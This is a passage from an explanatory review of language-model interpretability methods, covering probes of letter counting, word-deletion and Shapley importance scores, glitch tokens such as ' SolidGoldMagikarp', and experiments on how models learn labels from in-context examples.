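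That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The logit-lens analysis used about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead at the end. A component that always promotes "1" would appear to suppress the correct answer on these prompts, but it would help on prompts where the answer is 1. Activation patching gave some further support for it, because one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently pushed against the right answer. No single head stood out as carrying the letter information to the end of the prompt.

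*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether five small models could count the words in a list that repeated "apple" ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In all five, a probe could read the number of apples from the hidden states with high accuracy. In the three that failed, the wrong number became dominant in a feedforward block between 85% and 93% of the way through the network.

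Switching off this block in Llama-3.2-1B changed some of the wrong answers but never corrected them. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the block's output with its average over other prompts gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for lists of 10, 12 or 15. So the block contributes to the error but is not the whole cause.

Putting commas between the words corrected the count of ten apples in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not in Llama-3.2-1B. A researcher with only black-box access could therefore have used this perturbation to discover that two of the three failing models could give the right answer.

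The probe results are harder to interpret. In the lists Venkatesh used to train the probe, the number of apples always equaled the length of the list, so a probe that read only the length would have scored just as well. One behavioral result suggests that this matters. Qwen2.5-3B counted ten apples correctly, but it still answered 10 when a banana replaced the fifth apple. It answered 0 for a list of only bananas, though, so its answers can't have depended on length alone.

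### What the word stores and what the question adds

If a probe at the end of a prompt predicts the correct letter count while the model outputs a wrong one, the probe may be relying on information that comes with the word whatever the prompt asks, or on something simpler than the count, such as the word's length. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that the model has knowledge of the answer that it fails to output. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) controls for both possibilities in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

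To test for information that comes with the word, they placed it in a sentence that contains no question: *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* When the model processes "cat", the only text before it is *The word "*, so whatever a probe can read from the word's tokens at that point doesn't depend on any question.

For simpler clues, they calculated a word-only floor. This is the best score that a predictor can reach from basic facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains in no particular order. The predictor also knows which letter the question is about, if there is one. What counts as evidence is then

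signal = probe's accuracy − word-only floor

In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried a signal for its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embedding, and the signal didn't increase reliably with model size. Some of it may reflect familiar tokens instead of spelling. For example, a probe that has learned to associate the token "ing" with a final g can correctly predict the last letter of a new word that ends in that token.

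Asking a question added a second signal at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. This signal grew with model size, but only in the second half of the network. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the signal for the last letter was 31 percentage points at the word's own tokens and 26 at the end of the prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was 34 at the word's tokens and 43 at the end of the prompt, so the end of the prompt held more readable information about the last letter than the word did.

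Most of this effect depended on the question. About 70% of the increase for the last letter appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, while asking a different question about the word's characters accounted for 8%. Acharya and colleagues don't know what produces the late signal. The model may be computing the answer, combining information from several tokens, or making existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

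The choice of baseline changed some of their conclusions completely. To find out how much of the last-letter signal remained without the question, they calculated

share remaining = (accuracy without question − baseline) ÷ (accuracy with question − baseline)

When the prompt included three worked examples, half of the signal seemed to remain relative to a baseline of the most common answer, but none remained relative to the word-only floor. The probe was apparently detecting clues such as the word's length and its set of letters.

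Counting was affected even more. In the first version of the task, the probe beat the word-only floor in just 2 of the 16 models. Words in which a letter occurs three times tend to be long, so length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. Matching the words' lengths wasn't enough, because a predictor could also use the number of repeated letters or which letter was being counted.

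The researchers therefore rebuilt the task to remove these clues as well. For example, "eleven" and "coffee" both have six letters, four of them distinct, but "e" occurs three times in "eleven" and twice in "coffee". On the rebuilt task, with three worked examples, the probe beat the floor in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. Most of these models encode something about letter counts beyond the obvious clues, but the original task couldn't have established this.

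Acharya and colleagues didn't rerun the probes of Datta and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of those probes' 80% accuracy would remain under these controls. On the rebuilt counting tasks, the probe was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, regardless of model size. This gap is the remaining evidence for the claim that models encode the count but don't output it. But the comparison favors the probe, which learned from hundreds of labeled examples while the models were given three. The study also didn't change any hidden states, so it can't show whether the models use the information that the probe reads.

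### One-step answers and current models

The letter-counting results come from small open models that had to answer in one step, without spelling out the word first. Even GPT-J could often spell a word when it couldn't answer a yes-or-no question about it. Datta and colleagues mention reports that GPT-4 struggled to count letters unless it could reason step by step or use tools, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

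None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to those models. Models that reason before answering can write out a word letter by letter and count as they go. If that reasoning can't be turned off, an outsider can't run the one-step test, and a correct count doesn't show whether the model had the number available before it started spelling.

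## What does deleting or replacing a token show?

To find out which words in a prompt a model relies on, researchers often delete or replace words and score each word's importance by how much the output changes. These scores are easy to misread. Two words can give the model the same information, so deleting either one alone has no effect. Deleting a word also leaves a gap in the sentence, and the model may be responding to that gap as well as to the loss of the word.

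### Scoring a word

The simplest score is leave-one-out importance:

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where x is the full input and f is the probability of the model's original answer. This is the effect size used earlier with its sign reversed, so a word scores highly if deleting it makes the answer much less likely. In "I was not disappointed", the word "not" scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

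Suppose a model flags a review as a complaint if it contains "dreadful" or "boring", and a review contains both. Deleting either word leaves the other in place, so the flag stays and both words score 0.

The Shapley value avoids this by testing each word alongside every possible combination of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For an input of n words,

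φ(i) = sum over all sets S without word i of: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S remain and |S| is the number of words in S. The result is the average change from adding word i if the words arrive in random order. *TokenShapley* (2025), for example, uses Shapley values to trace each token of a model's answer to tokens in a source text.

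An interaction term measures whether two words have more effect together than they do separately:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The table compares two models. The output is 1 if the model flags the review and 0 if it doesn't.

| | OR: either word is enough | AND: the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 |
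| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each word | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Under OR, a word contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, while under AND it contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second. Its average contribution over the two orders is ½ in both cases.

Leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero in the OR model, just as it would for a model that ignores them. In the AND model, it gives each word a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1. Shapley values always add up to the change in output, but here they are ½ for each word in both models, and they would be the same for a model that adds half a point per word.

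The interaction term separates all three rules, since it is 0 for the model that adds. But it doesn't identify a rule by itself, because a model that flags a review only when neither word is present also has an interaction of +1. With two words, listing all four outputs is easier than summarizing them. With 20 words there are more than a million combinations, so researchers have to sample or summarize.

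Even the full list would describe only how the output depends on the words, and not how the model represents them.

### Sentences with holes

Calculating Shapley values for "I was not disappointed" means giving the model reviews such as "I not", "was disappointed" and an empty string. These are off-distribution inputs, unlike nearly everything the model saw in training. When the output changes, the cause may be the missing information, the oddity of what is left, or both.

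Sometimes a model doesn't react to the oddity of an input with missing words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction, repeatedly deleting the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tried it on a model that answers questions about a passage, one that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and one that answers questions about pictures. The inputs shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words on average.

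One question about the inventor Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut it to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people were given reduced questions, their score on the reading task fell from 81 to 32.

In another case, a passage described where two football teams had practiced, and the question asked about the Broncos. The scoring method ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. The low score was accurate, because the model's answer didn't depend on the word. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, not the scoring method.

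The scores were also unstable. Deleting one unimportant word from a question about a company that won a free advertisement changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A word's score therefore applies only to the exact sentence the researcher tested.

The models in these experiments are old. The reading model had to choose an answer from the passage even when the question was nonsense, whereas a current chatbot can ask what a question like "did" means. Feng and colleagues also trained the reading model to be uncertain about reduced questions. The shortest questions that kept its answer then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

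In other cases, the oddity of the altered input accounts for most of the effect. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average color, which cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still held enough information to identify most of the objects, so the first classifier must have failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

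Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of importance scores. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. However, the retrained classifier is a different model, and if it can get the same information from other pixels, its accuracy won't fall even if the original classifier relied on the removed ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test consistently favors blurry heat maps. Outsiders can't run the test on a commercial model because they can't retrain it from scratch.

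In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead that, for a single trained model, the change to the input is clearly what changed the output. The problem, in their view, is that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. If the model never saw inputs with missing tokens during training, its response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose.

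One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the two outputs. But the sentiment training data never included the mask token, so every score depends on an output the model had no data to learn.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging over likely replacements. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy on two classification tasks. Using the mask token and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. Deletion was as much as 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method, and averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse. With only black-box access, someone can delete or replace words,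 but blocking attention requires control of the model.

They also trained models on ordinary examples mixed with copies that had most of their tokens removed. Accuracy on such copies rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average. This is a good solution only for people who train their own models, but it also confirms that much of the effect of removing words can come from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered text.

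### An impossibility theorem

Importance scores would have another problem even if every edited input looked normal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a score can tell someone how the output would change if one input changed slightly. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over some set of baseline inputs.
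- Linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

Suppose a model approves loans using only the applicant's income. The probability of approval is 0.6 at an income of $50,000 and 0.4 at the baseline income of zero. By completeness, the score for income must be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The score would be the same whether the probability rose or fell just above $50,000, so an applicant could be wrong to read the positive score as advice to earn more.

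The proof generalizes this example. For any behavior near the input and any score, one can construct a model that has both, by adjusting what the model does further away. Suppose a user has two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input and chooses between them from the score alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second hypothesis is true. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the score is no better than guessing.

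The theorem assumes a flexible class of models and inputs that vary continuously, like income or the brightness of a pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with more than a few separate values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deletion. But Shapley values fail in a similar way on the OR and AND models. They are identical for both models, even though deleting one word changes the output of the AND model and not the OR model.

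A worst-case theorem might also be too pessimistic about networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict whether increasing an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

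There is a simple alternative, which is to change the input and look. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Then n random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for just over 90%.

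Hase and colleagues found something similar with text. They looked for the small set of words that best preserved a model's confidence in its answer, and allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. These results favor direct experiments. To learn whether "not" affects a model's answer, a researcher should edit "not" and read the answer, instead of scoring every word and interpreting the scores.

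*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings, with a proof checked by computer. If two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either of them, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. If "dreadful" and "boring" usually appear in the same reviews, a ranking of the two words may therefore reflect one training run more than the task.

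### Replacements, fillers and combinations

Replacing a word instead of deleting it can avoid leaving an odd sentence. Changing "not" to "very" in "I was not disappointed" gives a normal sentence, so oddity can't explain the model's answer. But the experiment now compares "not" with "very", and it would give a different result with "never". This method therefore measures a word's importance only relative to the chosen replacement.

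Another reply is to average over many replacements, or fillers, drawn from a language model:

importance = f(x) − sum over fillers w of: P(w given the other words) × f(x with w in the gap)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model fills the gap in "I was ___ disappointed" with "very" half the time, "slightly" 30% of the time and "not" 20% of the time. If the model under study gives these versions "yes" probabilities of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.90, the weighted average is 0.225. The importance of "not" is then 0.90 − 0.225 = 0.675, compared with 0.85 under deletion. Unlike the deletion score, this score depends on the language model's guesses as well as on the model under study.

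Replacing tokens with fillers often did worst in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. They used accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the edited text was, which may make fillers look worse than they are. If a filler turns "not disappointed" into "very disappointed", a good model *should* change its answer, but the researchers would count that as an error. The result therefore shows that fillers add new information while removing the old, but not that the filled sentences were odd.

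Recent work on language models has made more progress with combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is a positive word. SPEX identifies the pair as a unit. It represents the output as a sum of effects, one for each group of words, and searches for the few groups with large effects. In the two-word example above, the effect for the pair is a quarter of the interaction term, so its sign distinguishes OR from AND.

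Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 inputs, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the search to about a tenth of the computation. They found that when a group of words has a strong joint effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. This held for more than 80% of the strongest effects they measured. ProxySPEX therefore trains decision trees, which learn such patterns well, to predict the model's output from the words that remain after deletion, and then reads the important groups from the trees.

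The ProxySPEX paper tested its method on film reviews, questions about text, and pictures with captions, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the questions. ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on new masked inputs about 20% better than the best method that scores words separately. Removing the words it chose also changed the output over 20% more. In the earlier work, SHAP was less accurate on the same kind of test than simply predicting the average output would have been.

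This is good evidence that language models respond to combinations that single-word scores miss. But the method needed between about 4,000 and 37,000 masked versions of a film review of 256 to 512 words, depending on the review's length and the settings. Butler and colleagues masked about half the words in those versions, and also in the inputs they used to check the predictions. The method therefore describes very well how a model responds to heavily masked text, but it's less clear how much of that carries over to ordinary text.

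Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are private, and presented the result as a demonstration of abstract reasoning. The method cannot support that claim. It identifies which combinations of words the output depends on, but the model could be combining them by reasoning or by recalling a familiar phrase.

Researchers who control the model can still use less disruptive kinds of removal, such as blocking attention to a token. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) removes tokens this way and uses Shapley values to measure how much vision-language models rely on text instead of the picture.

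### Glitch tokens

The mask token in Hase and colleagues' example was missing from the training data because of how a researcher set up the experiment. Some models also have ordinary-looking tokens that were missing from their training data, called glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) brought them to wide attention in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

Rumbelow and Watkins found these glitch tokens with white-box access. They grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose weights are public, and looked up the token nearest the center of each group. The same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were among the tokens closest to the center of all the embeddings.

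Rumbelow and Watkins got the famous replies through prompts alone, by asking ChatGPT and the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the strings. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 model gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words or produced insults. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it output "You are a banana" about half the time.

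They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with similar prompts, and most passed. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 were left, which they divided into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. They used the public list of tokens but no weights for this search, so black-box access would have been enough to find the abnormal tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. The text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary seemed to include Reddit threads, game logs and code from shopping websites, but the text it used to train the models may have lacked much of this material. Some tokens would then have almost never appeared in training. The embeddings fitted this explanation imperfectly. In the largest version of GPT-2, the strange tokens tended to be *farthest* from the center. One commenter pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for reading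 and predicting tokens, so training pushes unused tokens away from being predicted. That could produce patterns that wouldn't appear in a model that uses separate embeddings, as the commenter believed GPT-3 did.

### Predicting glitch tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used the explanation to make a prediction. When a model uses separate embeddings to read and predict tokens, training often shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens towards zero, so they looked for tokens with embeddings near zero. For models that use the same embeddings for both, they looked for tokens whose embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens.

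"Fishing for Magikarp" took the 2% of each model's vocabulary that looked most likely to be under-trained and prompted the model to repeat each token. The prompts make normal tokens very likely, so the paper counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

| Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
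| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |

The hit rate can be low even when the ranking is good, because if a model has only a few glitch tokens, most of the top 2% will be normal. Land and Bartolo ran a better check on OLMo, an open model, by prompting it with nearly every token. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens out of 49,575 tested. The top 2% contained 175 of these, while a random 2% would have contained about four.

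OLMo's training data is also public, so the researchers could count how often each token appeared in it. The measurements from the weights closely tracked these counts, for both common and rare tokens. This is much stronger evidence for the explanation than any strange reply. For StarCoder2, another open model, they traced several long tokens to a single document that used "Lorem ipsum" text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

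The same string can be a glitch token in one model and not in another. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as a glitch token only in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo suggest that GPT-J's training data was less similar than GPT-2's to the text used to build the vocabulary.

Findings from open models also helped with closed ones. Researchers asked Mistral's "medium" model to repeat strings that Llama 2 models usually can't, and it failed. This supported other evidence, from a leak, that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2. Prompts alone gave useful information about a private model here, but only because someone had already studied the weights of a related one.

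### The same failure with different causes

Behavior correctly showed that the tokens were abnormal, but it was much less useful for showing why, since a model can fail to repeat a token for several reasons. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website". Rumbelow and Watkins put this token in the "merely confused" group because it is part of a familiar word and rarely appears alone. The model had apparently learned the token well, but only as part of "website".

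Broader tests flag tokens that fail for even more reasons. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and counted any failure as a sign of a glitch token. They found 7,895 across seven models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used the same three tasks on ten models and classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically gave 0.1% to 1%. Many models miscount the letters in familiar words, so missing training data can't explain all the failures behind the larger figures.

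GlitchPatch, which appeared in October 2026, also repairs glitch tokens without changing the model, by splitting the same text into different tokens. One model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, but correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome". GlitchPatch keeps the original spelling and replaces the single token with smaller ones.

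GlitchPatch tests several ways of splitting each glitch token, keeps the split that works best and leaves other tokens alone. It fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. The obvious alternative is to stop the tokenizer from forming glitch tokens. In two models, that fixed 37% and 41% of them but broke many normal tokens. "Infrastructure" stopped working, for example, because the tokenizer builds it from the glitch token "rastructure".

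This is a cleaner experiment than deleting a word because the text stays the same and only its division into tokens changes. When the repair works, the model must have been able to handle the text, so the token caused the trouble. But the repair doesn't show what was wrong with the token. Splitting a word into smaller pieces might make it easier to spell even if the original token was common in training. Tang and colleagues partly address this problem by counting only tokens that the models couldn't repeat, and GlitchPatch still fixed 82% of those. That makes spelling a less likely explanation, though "bsite" shows that even a failure to repeat a token can have more than one cause.

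Glitch tokens are not just a problem of old models. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Did the replies reveal hidden concepts?

Some of the replies that Rumbelow and Watkins collected seemed to have themes. The GPT-3 model answered "Deity" for " Dragonbound" with all twelve versions of their prompt, and other tokens produced threats or remarks about religion. These replies might seem to show what the model associated with each token, or something that its normal output did not reveal. A later commenter on the post accepted that missing training data was the explanation, but still described the replies as "a glimpse of something odd underneath".

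A few replies suggest the model had some information about a token. For "InstoreAndOnline" it produced "Institute" and "Instruction", which also begin with "Inst". A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins thought GPT had been trained on the website of a real Peter Todd, which might have affected its replies to " petertodd". These tokens may have been rare in training rather than absent.

Other replies suggest the opposite. The GPT-3 model often gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, when it should always choose the most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one the model chose. If so, "You are a banana" was just one of those continuations, and there is little reason to read a meaning into it. Checking the token probabilities could have tested this guess without access to the weights.

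A consistent reply such as "Deity" is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the model has a concept for the token, because at temperature 0 even a meaningless embedding can produce the same answer every time. Someone with the weights could replace the embedding of " Dragonbound" with random numbers of a similar size and run the prompts again. If the replies were still about gods, the theme would have come from the prompt or the model's general tendencies rather than from anything it had learned about " Dragonbound".

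## What do changes to examples and hints in a prompt show?

Many prompts include worked examples. A prompt might list several film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and end with a review for the model to label. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model performs the task from the examples, with no change to its weights.

Changing an example's label leaves every sentence intact, so it avoids the gaps that deletion makes. This kind of perturbation also has the longest record of later checks. In 2022 and 2023, researchers drew conclusions from models' answers, and others have since looked for the mechanisms inside open models.

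### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every example in the prompt with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They report these as 12 models because they scored each one in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, but tested the two largest models on only six. Each prompt normally had 16 examples.

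Random labels lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Labels that were always wrong preserved 92% to 100% of the examples' benefit in three cases, but in a fourth they lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 10 points.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to use, and that the model then matches texts to labels using what it learned in training.

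The experiment supports the positive half of this conclusion better than the negative half, that models don't rely on the pairing of texts and labels. Under the direct method, several models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Random labels also follow no consistent pattern, so a model that could learn a pairing would have nothing to learn and might rely on its existing knowledge of reviews instead. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that labels did affect performance in some settings.

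### Recognizing a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that correct labels mix together. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of texts and labels from the prompt. Different label changes should affect the two abilities differently. For a model with only one of them, the ideal results would be:

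| Labels in the examples | Only recognizes tasks | Only learns pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | Right answers | Guessing |
| Flipped ("negative" for good reviews) | Right answers | Reversed answers |
| Unrelated ("0" and "1") | Guessing | Right answers in the new labels |

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes on 16 datasets, using prompts whose examples had correct, random or unrelated labels. With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With unrelated labels, small models did worse than with random ones, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. After only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with unrelated labels as with correct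 ones.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, also tried flipped labels. They gave models 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's later models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance, and so did the largest GPT-3 model, which had learned unrelated labels so well. Learning a new pairing seems easier than overriding a familiar one, so a failure to follow flipped labels doesn't show that a model can't learn from examples.

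The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% when the labels in the examples were flipped, while versions trained to follow instructions stayed at or above chance. But those versions did better with unrelated labels. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction training strengthens both the ability to learn from examples and the use of existing knowledge, especially the use of existing knowledge.

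These experiments used only the models' answers, and they showed that Min and colleagues' conclusion held best for smaller models with few examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse, at least on tasks they could do with correct labels.

The experiments couldn't show how a model learns a pairing. Pan and colleagues note that a model might connect "0" and "1" to a concept of sentiment it already has, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

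### Looking for the two abilities inside

If these abilities are separate, different parts of the network might be responsible for them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for such parts among the attention heads of six open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

They gave each head two scores. Let a be the head's output at the end of the prompt, and let u(y) be the output head's list of numbers for the label y. Then

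recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the labels' lists

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a·[u(correct label) − u(y′)] ÷ recognition score

A head that raises the scores of "positive" and "negative" equally has a high recognition score and a learning score near zero, while a head that raises "positive" above "negative" for a favorable review has a high learning score. Most of the heads that ranked highest on one score did not rank highest on the other.

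Yang and colleagues then switched off the top 3% of heads of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Without the learning heads, the model still usually gave one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often, so accuracy fell by about 30% while the share of answers that were valid labels fell by only about 10%.

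This result follows partly from the method, because the recognition score selects heads that push the output towards the labels, and removing them would be expected to produce fewer labels. There is more convincing evidence from a check that combined these ablations with changes to the prompt. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no pairing to learn, switching off the learning heads had little effect, while switching off the recognition heads still did great damage.

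These results therefore support the behavioral distinction between recognizing a task and learning it, but place the boundary differently. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a model that only recognizes the task does much better than guessing, because recognition includes distinguishing favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. In Yang and colleagues' account, the recognition heads supply only the set of possible labels, and a model without its learning heads is expected to guess among them. The learning heads, which attend mostly to the final review, must therefore do some of what the behavioral experiments attributed to recognition.

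### Which heads matter most?

Before these studies, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task.

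To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffled the labels in a prompt and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. A head scores highly if the replacement makes the right answer more likely. The method depends on shuffled labels making the right answer less likely, which is further evidence that models use the pairing of inputs with labels.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads still tended to have fairly high induction scores, and vice versa, which had made the results of earlier ablation studies misleading. Switching off the top induction heads lowered accuracy. But when they spared the ones that were also top function-vector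 heads, the effect in models with over a billion parameters was about the same as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads.

Yang and colleagues reported that removing induction heads does almost as much damage as removing recognition heads. They removed the top 3% of induction heads regardless of those heads' other roles, so the two results may be compatible. Even with white-box access, an ablation can remove more than the researcher intended, just as deleting "not" can.

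Copying also can't explain how models answer correctly when none of the examples has the right label. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, found attention heads that remove information irrelevant to the task. Given "Donald Trump, label:" with no examples, a model may answer "President" when the researcher wanted "Male". Examples help by filtering out the other possible answers. When the right label was missing from the examples, switching off these heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

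### A circuit for reading examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the whole path from examples to answer in three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts had lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", followed by an unlabeled sentence.

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and copies information, called the value, from the tokens whose keys match. Gao and Gao found that each label token in the prompt works like an entry in a lookup table. Its value is the label itself, such as "foo". Its key is the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant", which about twenty heads in the middle layers write to the label token. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with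 these keys and copy the matching labels.

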